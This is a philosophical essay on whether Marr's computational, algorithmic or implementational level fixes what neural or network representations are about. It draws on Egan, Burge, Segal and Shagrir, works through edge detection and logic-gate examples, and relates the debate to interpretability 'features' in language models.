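# Which explanatory level fixes what an internal representation is about

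## What are the three levels of explanation, and what is a representation's content?

Cognitive scientists explain much of what people and animals do by supposing that brains contain representations, internal states that stand for something else. A representation's content is what it stands for. For instance, a pattern of firing in a rat's hippocampus stands for a place in a maze, and the rat reaches the food because the pattern correctly represents the rat's location. Researchers who study artificial neural networks now also describe patterns of activity inside a language model as standing for things such as the Golden Gate Bridge or positive sentiment. Explanations in both fields rely heavily on content, but there is no generally accepted account of how representations get their content.

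We can explain the same system by the task it performs, the procedure it follows, or its physical workings. These explanations involve different things, so they tend to suggest different answers about what a given state stands for. In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr set out the vocabulary usually used to distinguish them.

### Marr's three levels

Marr introduced the three levels with the example of a supermarket cash register. An explanation at the computational level covers what the device does and why. The register adds. Addition takes a pair of numbers to a single number, such as (3, 4) to 7, and its properties hold however the numbers are written: order and grouping make no difference, adding zero changes nothing, and every number has an inverse that cancels it. The register adds rather than multiplies because addition matches the rules people accept about bills. Someone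 who buys nothing pays nothing. The order in which goods reach the cashier doesn't affect the total, and neither does splitting them into two piles and paying for each separately. Buying an item and returning it for a refund costs nothing overall.

The algebraic laws Marr attached to these rules (zero, commutativity, associativity, inverses) don't quite define addition, though he wrote that the rules do. An operation that combines *x* and *y* into the cube root of *x*³ + *y*³ obeys all four laws, and under it a $3 loaf and a $4 cheese would cost about $4.50 together. A further rule, that two identical items cost twice as much as one, excludes this operation. (Read literally, the rule about piles excludes it too, but only by assuming that the shopper adds up the two payments.) The slip doesn't harm the example, but it shows that facts about a task can narrow down the function a device computes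 without picking out exactly one.

An explanation at the algorithmic level describes a notation and a procedure. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Arabic numerals make it easy to spot a power of ten, binary makes it easy to spot a power of two, and Roman numerals make multiplication difficult. With Arabic numerals, the register can add the rightmost digits first and carry whenever a column exceeds nine, though other procedures would give the same totals.

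The implementational level covers the hardware. In *Marr's Three Levels* (1991), the philosopher Ron McClamrock mentions that a digit can be built as the position of a metal wheel with ten notches or as electrical states in a digital circuit. A child who adds on paper from right to left may follow the same algorithm as the register, though the physical process is completely different. Each level can be realized in many ways at the level below. An earlier statement of the idea, Marr and Poggio's *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* (1976), had four "nearly independent" levels rather than three, with a separate one for the mechanisms between algorithm and hardware.

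Marr's computational level covers both what a system computes and why, but his readers often drop the "why". Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, think this loses what is distinctive about the level. Their example is the neural integrator, a brainstem circuit that receives signals coding how fast the eye is moving and outputs signals coding where the eye should be. The circuit integrates over time because an eye's change of position is the integral of its velocity. A circuit that factorised its inputs would send the eyes to the wrong place. Details about the neurons alone can't explain why the circuit integrates, because part of the explanation is a fact about the eye.

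Interpreters of Marr also disagree about what belongs at the computational level. In *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, Shagrir and Bechtel describe three rival readings. Most interpreters take the level to state a task in terms of contents, such as getting from light intensities to the edges of objects. The philosopher Frances Egan takes it to specify only a mathematical function. Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver treat it as an incomplete sketch of a mechanism. If the computational level includes contents by definition, then the claim that it fixes content is true but uninformative. For example, on Shagrir and Bechtel's reading of Marr, a computational description of the adding machine already includes the fact that its inputs and outputs represent numbers, and leaves the choice between Arabic and binary numerals to the algorithmic level. Such a description mentions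 a content without explaining what makes it the right one.

### Grain and context

A level in Marr's sense is a kind of analysis, and it doesn't depend on the size of the thing analyzed. Biologists use the word differently when they rank molecules below cells and cells below organs; Bechtel and Shagrir call those levels of organization. A neuron's small size doesn't place it at the implementational level. One can ask what function a single neuron computes and why the animal needs that function, by what steps the neuron computes it, and which ion channels carry out those steps. The blood supply of the whole brain is much larger than a neuron, but it belongs to the implementational level if it belongs to any.

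McClamrock thinks Marr's scheme makes the confusion easy, because each step down a level changes both the grain, meaning how finely one divides the system into parts, and the context, meaning how much of a part's surroundings the description of that part includes. Context can change while grain stays the same. In a carburettor, for example, an air valve is a choke if it sits above the fuel jets and a throttle if it sits below them, even if the two valves are physically identical. Computer instructions are a closer analogy to representation. The same instruction, "store the contents of this register at that address", can set the carry digit of an addition at one point in a program and append a letter to a line of text at another.

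McClamrock's solution is to treat the number of levels of organization as an empirical question. A system might have none, and a real computer, where one program runs on top of another, has far more than one. At each level, a researcher can ask what the structure is, what its parts contribute to the whole, and how its basic operations work. McClamrock gives an example of a dispute that arose from assuming there are only three levels. The psychologist Donald Broadbent held that the neural network models of James McClelland and David Rumelhart only described how ordinary psychological theories are implemented. McClelland and Rumelhart replied that their models were the ones at the algorithmic level. If a brain can have several algorithmic levels nested inside each other, the two sides had little to disagree about.

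So the question "which level fixes content?" can combine two separate questions. The first is whether the representations are single neurons, groups of neurons, or something larger. The second is how much of the rest of the system, and of the world outside it, one has to take into account to settle a state's content. The storage instruction example suggests that examining the part alone, in any amount of detail, would not reveal whether it concerns a carry digit or a letter.

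### Content, vehicle and misrepresentation

A representation has two sides. Its vehicle is the physical state or structure that carries the content, and whatever a representation causes, it causes through its vehicle. Its content sets a condition for accuracy. Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, separates the two with a device that adds. A first mapping, *f*<sub>R</sub>, takes physical states *p* to numerals. A second, *f*<sub>I</sub>, takes numerals to numbers. The device adds if, whenever the states *p*₁ and *p*₂ cause it to go into state *p*₃,

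*f*<sub>I</sub>(*f*<sub>R</sub>(*p*₃)) = *f*<sub>I</sub>(*f*<sub>R</sub>(*p*₁)) + *f*<sub>I</sub>(*f*<sub>R</sub>(*p*₂)).

The numerals are the vehicles and the numbers are their contents. Justifying *f*<sub>R</sub> means showing that the device really contains vehicles, and justifying *f*<sub>I</sub> means showing that those vehicles mean what the theorist takes them to mean.

Misrepresentation occurs when a vehicle is active but what it stands for is absent or is not as represented. It differs from mechanical failure. Suppose a cashier keys in 8 for a loaf that costs $3. Every wheel turns as it should, and the total is the correct sum of the numbers entered. If the wheel in the eighth notch stands for the price of the loaf, the register misrepresents that price, but if the wheel stands for the number eight, nothing inside the register is in error. We can't judge whether the state is accurate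 until we settle what it is about, and the levels suggest different answers. A mechanic's description refers to a notch, and a description of the procedure refers to a digit in the units column. The "what" part of the computational level refers to a number, and the "why" part refers to money that a customer owes.

Designers and shopkeepers decide what the digits on a cash register mean, but nobody decided what activity in the rat's hippocampus means. Trained networks fall in between, because engineers choose the training data and the objective but generally don't assign meanings to the states that develop inside. A theory of content explains what makes a vehicle have one content rather than another when no interpreter settles the matter. Egan lists four widely accepted constraints on such a theory in neuroscience. It should yield determinate contents, allow for misrepresentation, avoid presupposing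 the meaning it sets out to explain, and fit the way scientists actually assign contents. A theory must meet the first two together, because a state can be inaccurate only if it has a definite condition for accuracy.

### Two senses of "feature"

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a trained network's behaviour by the mechanisms inside it. Its central term is "feature", which researchers use for both vehicles and contents, as Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. When a network represents the Golden Gate Bridge, the feature in the vehicle sense is something like a direction in the network's activation space, which is a particular pattern across the numbers that the network computes at some stage. In the content sense, the feature is the bridge itself.

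Published definitions of "feature" differ on whether a feature is a content or a vehicle. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) defines a feature as "a human-interpretable input property" that a model encodes, which makes it a content. For example, given the word "dog", a model may extract the features "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats a feature as a vehicle, a geometric structure in activation space that corresponds to a concept, and says that strengthening or suppressing this structure should change the model's behaviour.

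Even within the vehicle sense, researchers disagree about the unit. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions in activation space and nodes in circuits, among others, and attributes the variety to "genuine disagreement about the right level of analysis". In McClamrock's terms, the disagreement is about grain. Researchers moved away from neurons because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. A better unit would show researchers where to find the vehicles, but not what the vehicles are about. According to *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024), people can also mistake the content, because they often try to understand features through a network's inputs when the features may really concern its output or a hidden step in between.

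Suppose, as the title of *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) suggests, that a vehicle researchers have labelled "coffee" becomes active on text about coffins. The network may be misrepresenting coffins as coffee. Or the label may be wrong, and the vehicle may stand for something both words share, such as their first four letters, in which case the network made no mistake. A record of when the vehicle is active is consistent with both explanations, so choosing between them requires at least a partial theory of content.

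### What theories of content are made from

Most theories of content use the same few ingredients, and the honeybee's dance contains all of them. When a forager returns to the hive, it dances in a direction that varies with the direction of the nectar, and the duration of its waggles varies with the distance. Other bees then fly to that spot.

The dance correlates with the nectar's location. Theories built on correlation say, roughly, that a state means *cat* if cats cause it and certain further conditions hold. Those conditions have to do most to determine the content, because correlation alone allows too many candidates. A large rat on a dark night may cause the same state, and without some restriction the state would mean *cat or large rat in the dark* and could never be wrong. A cat across the garden also produces a catlike pattern on the retina, which is an equally good link in the causal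 chain. As Egan puts it, everything along the chain seems to qualify as the content.

A representation's function seems to explain how it can be wrong. The bees' dance presumably evolved because it led other bees to nectar, so a dance that sends them to an empty field has failed to perform its function and counts as an error. Ruth Millikan developed the first theory of this kind in 1984. But a single history of selection often supports several descriptions of the function, and each description implies a different content.

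Structural match is the relation a map has to its territory. In the honeybee dance, longer waggles go with longer distances to nectar. Similarly, operations in the neural integrator mirror relations between the speed and position of the eye. But similarity is symmetric, so it can't by itself explain why the dance represents the nectar and the nectar doesn't represent the dance. Any set of internal states is also likely to match a great many things in the world, so something besides structural match has to determine which of them the states represent.

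Theories often also require that later processing use the state. A bee's dance guides the bees that watch it, whereas nothing in a tree uses the tree's rings. Williams and colleagues report a similar argument by Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann that a language model's state can carry information about whether a sentence is true, but doesn't count as a belief unless the model uses it to produce appropriate behaviour. Theorists can combine these ingredients in many ways, but Egan reasonably worries that the more elaborate the relation becomes, the harder it is to see why *that* relation should determine content.

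### The question and its possible answers

Suppose there are two candidate contents for a vehicle in a brain or network. To ask what content consists in is to ask which facts give the vehicle one content and not the other. These could be facts about the system's task and surroundings, its procedure, its physical workings, or some mixture. This question is easy to confuse with the separate question of what evidence would show which content the vehicle has.

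Marr reports an argument by Kent Stevens about whether the visual system represents the orientation of a surface by angles or by some function of them, such as cosines. An error of fixed size in a cosine, δ*c*, produces an error in the angle θ of roughly δ*c* / sin θ, which becomes very large as θ approaches zero. People's errors in judging orientation were about the same size across a wide range of orientations, so Stevens concluded that the visual system uses the angles themselves. The errors are evidence that the states stand for angles, but they don't *make* the states do so, since the states presumably stood for angles before anyone ran an experiment. Marr also thought recordings from neurons could help to reveal which representations a brain uses, but urged "extreme caution" until researchers know what information the system needs to represent.

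The same fact can be both evidence for a representation's content and part of what fixes that content. If content consists partly in how later processing uses a vehicle, then changing the vehicle and observing the downstream effects tests one of the things that determine it. If content consists in evolutionary history, the same experiment gives indirect evidence at best, because that history isn't part of the present activity being changed. Marr preferred to start at the computational level because he thought an algorithm is easier to understand through the problem it solves than through the hardware. This is advice about discovery, and it is compatible with any view of what fixes content.

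The possible answers are these:

- The computational level alone. A state is about whatever the system has to keep track of in order to do its task in its normal surroundings. Marr's account of how vision detects edges invites this reading.
- The algorithmic level alone. A state's content comes from its role in a procedure. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) leans this way: the content of a mental structure depends on which algorithm it implements, if any, because the algorithm is what divides the system into meaningful variables.
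- The implementational level alone. This is hard to square with the child and the cash register, who both represent numbers and have no mechanism in common. Physical facts might still be needed to settle which computation a device performs.
- Several levels jointly, as in the philosopher Nicholas Shea's theory, which looks both to the task a system performs and to the algorithm by which it performs it.
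- A choice relative to the explanatory purpose. On Egan's view, the same state in a frog may represent flies in an explanation of the frog's place in its environment, and small dark moving things in an explanation of its visual mechanisms.

The last answer is easy to confuse with a milder one, pluralism about vehicles. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has a single true decomposition into parts, and think the best decomposition depends on whether one wants to control the network's outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception. Someone could accept this and still hold that each vehicle, once picked out, has one content regardless of what anyone wants to explain.

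Two cash registers illustrate how the other answers differ. Both produce the same totals for the same shop, so they perform the same task. One adds column by column and carries, while the other starts from the first price and counts upward a cent at a time. Only the first has a state that stands for a carried digit. It seems to follow that the task can't supply the content of every internal state, unless "the task" includes subtasks like dealing with a column that exceeds nine, in which case the task description already includes part of the procedure. The algorithm distinguishes these internal states but doesn't determine what the digits count, since adding and carrying work the same way for cents and grams of flour.

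## Does the task a system performs in its environment fix what its states are about?

The digits in a cash register represent cents because the register is used in a shop. The states of a visual system may similarly get their content from what the system has to detect in its surroundings. This is the computational-level answer, and much of the philosophical debate about it has concerned Marr's account of edge detection in vision.

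### Marr's edge detector

For Marr, vision starts from an array of light intensities. Sharp changes in intensity are worth finding because they often correspond to something in the scene. At a sudden jump in brightness, the rate of change (the first derivative) peaks, and the second derivative switches from positive to negative. A point where the second derivative changes sign is called a zero-crossing.

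A row of six points might have intensities 10, 10, 10, 50, 50 and 50. The second difference at a point is the sum of its two neighbors' intensities minus twice its own. At the four inner points, this gives 0, 40, −40 and 0. The sign changes between the third and fourth points of the row, where the intensity jumps.

Real images are noisier, and second differences amplify noise. In the row 10, 10, 12, 10, 50, 48, 50, 50, the jump is still obvious to the eye, but the second differences are 2, −4, 42, −42, 4, −2. The sign changes five times, and four of those changes come from noise. Smoothing the row first removes them. If we replace each inner intensity with a weighted average, half from the point itself and a quarter from each neighbour, the row becomes 10.5, 11, 20.5, 39.5, 49, 49.5, with second differences 9, 9.5, −9.5, −9. The only remaining sign change is at the jump.

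Marr's detector does the same in two dimensions. It blurs the image with a bell-shaped Gaussian function *G*, whose width σ sets how much fine detail disappears, and then applies the Laplacian ∇², the sum of the second derivatives in the horizontal and vertical directions. The two steps combine into a single filter, the Laplacian of a Gaussian. At a distance *r* from its centre, the filter has the value

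∇²*G*(*r*) = −(1/πσ⁴) (1 − *r*²/2σ²) exp(−*r*²/2σ²).

The Laplacian has no preferred orientation, so the system does not need a separate filter for every direction. Wide filters pick up blurry changes, such as the soft border of a shadow, and narrow ones pick up fine detail.

Marr thought that cells in the retina, and in the relay between the eye and the cortex, carry the filter's output, with one type firing for positive values and another for negative values. If neighbouring cells of the two types are both firing strongly, a zero-crossing must lie between them, so a unit that fires only when both do will detect it without any cell having to respond to the value zero. Marr may have been wrong about the details of human vision. Georgeson, in *Early spatial vision*, reports experiments on perceived blur that favour a model in which people find edges at the peaks of first-derivative filters.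 But on a clean step the peak and the zero-crossing fall in the same place, and the same question arises for both models about what the resulting state stands for.

Different scenes can produce the same light intensities. The intensity at a point depends on how much light falls on a surface and what fraction the surface reflects. Suppose a dark surface that reflects a tenth of the light meets a pale one that reflects half, under an even light of 100 units. The intensities are 10 on one side and 50 on the other. Now suppose a single pale surface lies partly in shadow, with 20 units of light on the shaded part and 100 on the rest. The intensities are again 10 and 50. A system that receives only these intensities could not tell the boundary between two surfaces from the edge of a shadow.

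Marr avoided calling zero-crossings "edges" because the word suggests a physical boundary, and wrote that "we have no right to call these edges" without a further argument. He argued that the things that change the light in a scene, such as creases, scratches and shadows, mostly have definite locations. So if filters of several neighbouring sizes all produce zero-crossings at the same place and orientation, a single physical phenomenon probably caused them. Marr called this the spatial coincidence assumption. It is a claim about the world rather than the filters, and applying it requires at least two filter sizes.

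A change in reflectance, illumination, depth or surface orientation may cause a zero-crossing. Marr's argument connects zero-crossings with the world outside the eye, but it doesn't settle whether they are about boundaries or shadows.

### Burge's argument from duplicates

The philosopher Tyler Burge, in *Individualism and Psychology* (1986), used Marr's theory against individualism, the thesis that people who are identical in all internal physical respects are also identical psychologically. Egan (1991), in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic*, sets out the argument in steps, which run roughly as follows:

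1. Marr's theory explains vision by ascribing contents to visual states.
2. What gives a visual state its content is the kind of physical thing that normally causes it and to which it normally applies.
3. So if different things had regularly caused the states, their contents would have been different.
4. We can conceive of surroundings, perhaps with different laws of optics, where different things regularly cause exactly the same physical events in a person's eyes and nervous system.
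5. In those surroundings, the person's visual states would have different contents, even if the person's body had the same physical history.
6. Marr's theory sorts some perceptual states by their contents.
7. So individualism is false of the theory of vision.

In Burge's example, a person regularly sees small shadows and occasionally mistakes a similar-looking crack for one. A physical duplicate lives where light behaves differently and cracks regularly cause the same internal states. Burge concludes that the first person's states represent shadows and the duplicate's represent cracks. This answer is appealing partly because it accounts for the error. When a crack fools the first person, the state is inaccurate because shadows normally cause it, while the duplicate's identical state is accurate.

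If normal causes determine content, then content depends on the surroundings, whether or not psychologists should use content to sort mental states. Egan criticizes the part of the argument about sorting. She doubts that the contents belong to Marr's theory, since he might have mentioned them only to make the mathematics intelligible. Suppose Marr's theory correctly describes someone's vision, and she moves to a place where, on Burge's view, her visual states have different contents. If the contents were part of the theory, a different theory would now be true of her, even though her visual system works as before. Egan finds this implausible.

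Burge could reply that one trip doesn't change what *normally* causes a state, so the traveller's states might keep their old contents for some time. But this reply wouldn't help with a duplicate who had always lived in the other place. In *Individualism, Computation, and Perceptual Content* (1992), Egan also points out, as textual evidence, that Marr accepted the formula for the filter, which mentions no shadows or surfaces, as an adequate description of what the retina does. But Marr also wanted to know why the retina should compute that formula, and his answer did mention surfaces and shadows.

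Egan concluded in 1992 that computational theories are individualistic about mental states and usually "externalist" about content, meaning that duplicates in different surroundings can have states with different contents. So Egan, though a critic of Burge, accepted much of what he said about perceptual content. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, few philosophers in the early 21st century denied Burge's view that physically identical thinkers can differ in their thoughts. But the standard examples are concepts such as *water*, and the content of a state that registers a change in brightness might be fixed differently.

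### A broader content, and a component in the wrong place

In *Seeing What Is Not There* (1989), Gabriel Segal rejected the claim that normal local causes determine the contents in Marr's theory. He held that the theory would give both duplicates the same content, broad enough to cover what each of them sees. In *Does Twin Earth Rest on a Mistake?*, Farkas calls this kind of reply the natural way to resist Burge's example. On this reply, the person acquires the same concept in either place, and it applies to both shadows and cracks.

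Segal held this view not only to save individualism but also because he thought that what a state represents at one stage of vision is tightly constrained by what the next stage uses. In the two duplicates, every later stage does the same thing with the state. The difference between a shadow and a crack never affects the processing, so it's hard to see why a theory of the processing should include it.

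Segal needs a content that all possible duplicates share, not just the two in Burge's example, and the state could have a different normal cause in each further environment. Egan objected in 1991 that the shared content would have to be "wildly disjunctive", with one alternative for every possible normal cause. Segal might look for a single property instead, such as being a thin dark mark on a surface, which both shadows and cracks have. That covers the two original environments, but in some other environment a normal cause presumably won't be a mark on a surface. Broadened to cover every environment, the content becomes "whatever produces this pattern in the image". Egan argued that such a content would explain nothing about later processing that the pattern itself doesn't explain. It would also leave the state with very few ways to be wrong.

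Martin Davies took Burge's side in 1991, using an example about two components to argue against individualism. One component of a visual system, the "visex", computes depth from the small differences between the images in the two eyes. A physically identical component in another creature's auditory system, the "audex", computes some property of sounds. If someone swapped the two, neither creature would behave differently. According to Shagrir's *Content, Computation and Externalism*, Burge and Davies both hold that systems with different contents are computationally different, even if they have the same formal structure. Egan instead counts the visex and the audex as one computational mechanism that happens to serve two purposes.

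There is less disagreement about content. Davies and Egan both interpret the component in terms of depth in a visual system and in terms of sound in an auditory one. Segal doesn't need the broad-content strategy here, which looks unattractive because no one would expect a sensory system to detect the property "depth or pitch". His view requires only that duplicates of a whole person have the same contents, and the two creatures are not duplicates. So the visex and audex show that a component's content depends on the rest of the system, as with McClamrock's storage instruction, but not that it depends on anything outside the body.

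The swap also shows that "task" is ambiguous. A relocated audex helps its new owner see depth, although it developed as part of a system for hearing. If its task is what it currently helps the creature do, its states represent depth. If its history determines its task, its states may still represent sounds, and they would then all be wrong even though the creature sees perfectly well.

### Visua and Twin Visua

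In *How to Think about Mental Content*, Egan later adapted an example of Segal's to compare the candidate contents directly. A mechanism called Visua computes the depth of nearby objects and surfaces from disparities in the retinal image. It succeeds partly because its states vary with edges (changes in depth). Its textbook describes it as representing edges. Light behaves differently on Twin Earth, so the states of a physical duplicate, Twin Visua, vary with shadows and not with the boundaries of objects. Tracking shadows there helps an organism see what is around it.

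The textbook's publisher wants one edition for both planets. Neither "edge" nor "shadow" will do, so the author invents "edgedow", a property that covers both. The candidates disagree about when Visua makes a mistake:

| Candidate content | A boundary triggers the state on Earth | A shadow triggers the state on Earth | Does it suit both mechanisms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | Accurate | Error | No: Twin Visua would nearly always be wrong |
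| Shadow | Error | Accurate | No: Visua would nearly always be wrong |
| Edgedow | Accurate | Accurate | Yes |

The content "edgedow" still depends on the surroundings, because a duplicate's states on some third planet could vary with neither edges nor shadows. It is therefore not the content Segal was looking for. The new edition sells badly on Earth, where readers dislike the vocabulary. Readers on each planet also need an appendix to get the answers they wanted, such as how an animal on Earth finds the boundaries of objects. Egan concludes that theorists choose contents partly to suit their audience.

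Poor sales show only that "edgedow" makes for a worse textbook, not that it is the wrong content. Someone who thinks Visua's states have one real content could say that the first edition reported it and the second replaced it with something vaguer. The example does show how little the correlations settle. They rule out "shadow" for Visua, because its states don't vary with shadows on Earth, but they can't rule out "edgedow", because every edge is an edgedow. As long as edges are the only edgedows that Visua normally responds to, states that correlate with edges also correlate with edgedows.

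Marr's notion of an edge is quite close to "edgedow". Egan (1999), in *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness*, reads Marr's edges as representing a change in surface orientation, depth, illumination or reflectance. On this reading, a detector's response to a shadow is not an error. The reading also somewhat weakens Burge's illustration, since a shadow changes the illumination and a crack usually changes the depth or the reflectance. Both duplicates could therefore have states with the same disjunctive content. For their contents to differ, Burge would need an environment in which the state's normal cause is not on Marr's list. His general argument allows for such an environment, but his example of shadows and cracks doesn't provide one.

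The same paper by Egan makes an exception of individual zero-crossings. Some of them correspond to things in the scene and others are artefacts of the imaging process, so Marr describes them as representing discontinuities in the image. Egan calls this Marr's "content of last resort", which he used only when he could find no suitable property in the scene. In 1992 she had seen no reason to say that such structures represented features of the image. This small change of mind suggests that Marr's text doesn't settle what his early visual states are about, even for a reader who knows it well.

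### Why this function suits the task

The arguments so far have mostly treated the environment as a source of causes, but Marr's "why" question brings it in differently. *Content individuation in Marr's theory of vision* treats this question as the part of his explanation that introduces environmental constraints. On Shagrir's proposed account of how to answer it, a function suits a task when the relations among the system's internal states mirror relations among the things they represent. The neural integrator is a clear case because it mirrors how the eye's position depends on its velocity.

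Edge detection fits the same pattern, given a condition on the lighting. Write the intensity along a row as *I* = *LR*, where *L* is the light falling on the surface and *R* is the fraction reflected. If the light is even, *L* is a constant and

*I*″ = *LR*″.

Since *L* is positive, the second derivative of the intensity changes sign exactly where the second derivative of the reflectance does. In the earlier example, the reflectances 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 have second differences 0, 0.4, −0.4, 0. Multiplying these by the 100 units of light gives 0, 40, −40, 0, the numbers the detector computed. The relation between the detector's inputs and outputs also holds on the surface, which explains why it is worth computing. Averaging the row's intensities would be just as easy, but it wouldn't locate the boundary.

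The explanation depends on facts about the world, as Burge would expect. If the light and the surface both vary, the second derivative becomes

*I*″ = *L*″*R* + 2*L*′*R*′ + *LR*″,

and the sign changes in the image no longer have to match those on the surface. They match well only when the light changes slowly compared with the surface. In a world of constantly flickering, sharply patterned light, the same filter would compute the same function, and computing it would be much less use for finding surfaces.

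Does the mirroring pick out one content? It does eliminate some. If every intensity in the row rises by 20, the second differences stay the same, so the filter's output can't stand for how bright the scene is. But suppose that the surface is uniform and the light varies. Now *R* is the constant, and

*I*″ = *RL*″.

In the earlier shadow example, the light levels 20, 20, 20, 100, 100, 100 have second differences 0, 80, −80, 0, and halving these gives 0, 40, −40, 0 again. The detector's states mirror the pattern of illumination as well as they mirrored the pattern of reflectance. Mirroring explains how the function could help to find either, but it doesn't determine which one the states represent.

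This shouldn't surprise Shagrir. In *Content, Computation and Externalism*, he argues that only formal features of what a system represents affect which computation it performs. Whether a state corresponds to green objects or rectangular ones makes no difference, as long as the objects form classes in the same way. He criticizes Burge for building specific contents into the computational description. He also takes contents as given, uses them to help determine which computation a device performs, and says that his main argument doesn't assume any particular theory of content. So it would be unfair to fault his reading of the "why" part for leaving the specific content open, but anyone who wants the computational level to fix content will need more than that reading provides.

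### What the output is for

The obvious addition is how the organism uses the detector's output. Two animals could have identical edge detectors and live in the same sunny landscape, but one uses the output to avoid walking into rocks and the other uses it to find shade. Both detectors respond to rocks and to shadows, so the correlations and the mirroring are the same. But a response to a shadow sends the first animal on a pointless detour, while it leads the second to a cool place to lie down. It seems reasonable to say that the first animal's state represents the boundary of an obstacle and the second's represents the border of a shadow.

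This improves on correlation and structure, and I think it is the best case for the computational-level answer. It treats the description of the task as a description of what the organism needs to get right. It also allows each state to be wrong regardless of how often the error happens. If the state was for avoiding rocks, an animal that took most shadows for rocks would still be mistaken.

But the task still allows several descriptions. The first animal needs to avoid rocks, solid things and painful collisions, and in its normal surroundings one policy achieves all three, so its state could represent the boundary of a rock, of a solid object, or of something that would hurt. A similar choice remains if we appeal to the evolved function of a toad's response to prey, or to a training objective such as predicting the next word, where the states could be about words or the things they describe.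 A more detailed account of the animal's needs might exclude some options, but it couldn't decide between those that coincide in every situation that has mattered to the animal, unless some further principle favours one of them.

It is even harder to tell from the task what the intermediate states are about. Avoiding rocks is something the whole animal does, and it could do so by touch, by echoes or with a different visual filter. Knowing the task therefore gives us no reason to expect a zero-crossing anywhere in the system, let alone one that represents a change in the image rather than in the scene. To say what such a state contributes, we have to know which steps the system takes between receiving light and steering around the rock.

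## Does the physical mechanism fix which computation is being performed?

A complete physical description of a device often fits more than one computation, even when the device has only two inputs and one output. So a neuroscientist could record from every cell in an animal's visual system, work out what makes each one fire, and still not know which computation the cells perform. This is called computational indeterminacy. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, trace the idea back to the electronic engineer Ralph Slutz in about 1950.

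### Two gates

A gate receives two voltages and emits one. A voltage is low if it is under 5 volts and high if between 5 and 10. The gate emits a high voltage if either input is high, and a low voltage otherwise. To describe it as a logic gate, we also have to say which voltage counts as 1 (true) and which as 0 (false).

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high is 1 | If low is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
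| High | High | High | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| High | Low | High | 1, 0 → 1 | 0, 1 → 0 |
| Low | High | High | 0, 1 → 1 | 1, 0 → 0 |
| Low | Low | Low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The circuit is the same in both columns. It computes OR when high counts as 1, because the output is 1 if at least one input is 1, and AND when low counts as 1, because the output is 1 only if both inputs are 1.

Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, describes a gate with three voltage ranges: low (0–3 volts), middle (4–6) and high (7–10). Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. Higher voltages always count as 1, and the question is whether the middle range counts as 0 or 1.

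| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | Middle grouped with high | Middle grouped with low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| High | Middle | Middle | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 0 → 0 |
| High | Low | Middle | 1, 0 → 1 | 1, 0 → 0 |
| Middle | High | Middle | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 1 → 0 |
| Middle | Middle | Middle | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| Middle | Low | Middle | 1, 0 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| Low | High | Middle | 0, 1 → 1 | 0, 1 → 0 |
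| Low | Middle | Middle | 0, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| Low | Low | Low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

If the middle range goes with high, the gate computes OR. If it goes with low, the gate computes AND.

The two-voltage gate has two definite vehicles, and only Egan's mapping *f*<sub>I</sub>, from vehicles to what they stand for, is left open. In the three-voltage gate, the vehicles themselves are open because the gate doesn't settle her mapping *f*<sub>R</sub>, from physical states to vehicles. Depending on how the voltages are grouped, 5 volts and 8 volts are either the same vehicle, like two people's handwritten sevens, or as different as a 0 and a 1.

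The same thing can happen in larger devices. Shagrir pairs the three-voltage gate with another that emits a high voltage if exactly one input is high, a low voltage if both inputs are low, and a middle voltage otherwise. When both gates receive two high voltages, the original gate emits high and its partner emits middle. If only high counts as 1, the outputs are 1 and 0, which is binary for two, and the device has added one and one. If middle also counts as 1, the outputs are 1 and 1, and the device is a pair of OR gates. So the circuit alone doesn't determine whether the device is an adding machine.

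The claim that a gate's truth table depends on how its voltages are grouped is much more modest than John Searle's claim that the wall behind him was running a word processor because some pattern in its molecules matched the program. Each grouping puts neighbouring voltages together, and the gate follows the resulting truth table every time.

### How common is it?

Some devices don't have the two-voltage gate's ambiguity. For example, a three-input gate that outputs whichever voltage at least two of its inputs have computes "majority" whether high or low counts as 1. Logicians call a function self-dual if swapping 1s and 0s in both its inputs and its output leaves it unchanged. Of the 2^(2^*n*) functions from *n* binary inputs to one binary output, 2^(2^(*n*−1)) are self-dual. For two inputs, that is 4 functions out of 16, and each of the four ignores one of its inputs, so any two-input gate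 that uses both inputs is indeterminate. For five inputs, only one function in 65,536 is self-dual.

These figures are calculated as if all functions were equally likely, but evolved functions aren't a random sample. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf conclude only that the burden of proof now falls on anyone who thinks the functions of interest to cognitive scientists are exceptions.

One possible real case is a neuron that helps locusts escape approaching objects. Part of the cell sums the signals that reach it. That part adds if the signals stand for numbers directly, but multiplies if they stand for the numbers' logarithms. For example, adding 2 and 3, the base-10 logarithms of 100 and 1,000, gives 5, the logarithm of their product, 100,000. Fabrizio Gabbiani's group found that the branches leading into this part compress their signals roughly logarithmically, and that a later part of the cell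 roughly reverses the compression. This is good evidence that the whole cell multiplies. In *Computational indeterminacy and explanations in cognitive science*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir argue more generally that scientists can single out a computation with the same methods they use to confirm physical hypotheses.

Nothing inside the summing part makes it a multiplier, since the same part could serve as an adder with different neighbours. Its neighbours seem to determine which operation it performs, but their own computations may be indeterminate too. If so, we can say only that the part multiplies *given* that its neighbours take logarithms and reverse them.

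### Shagrir's argument from content

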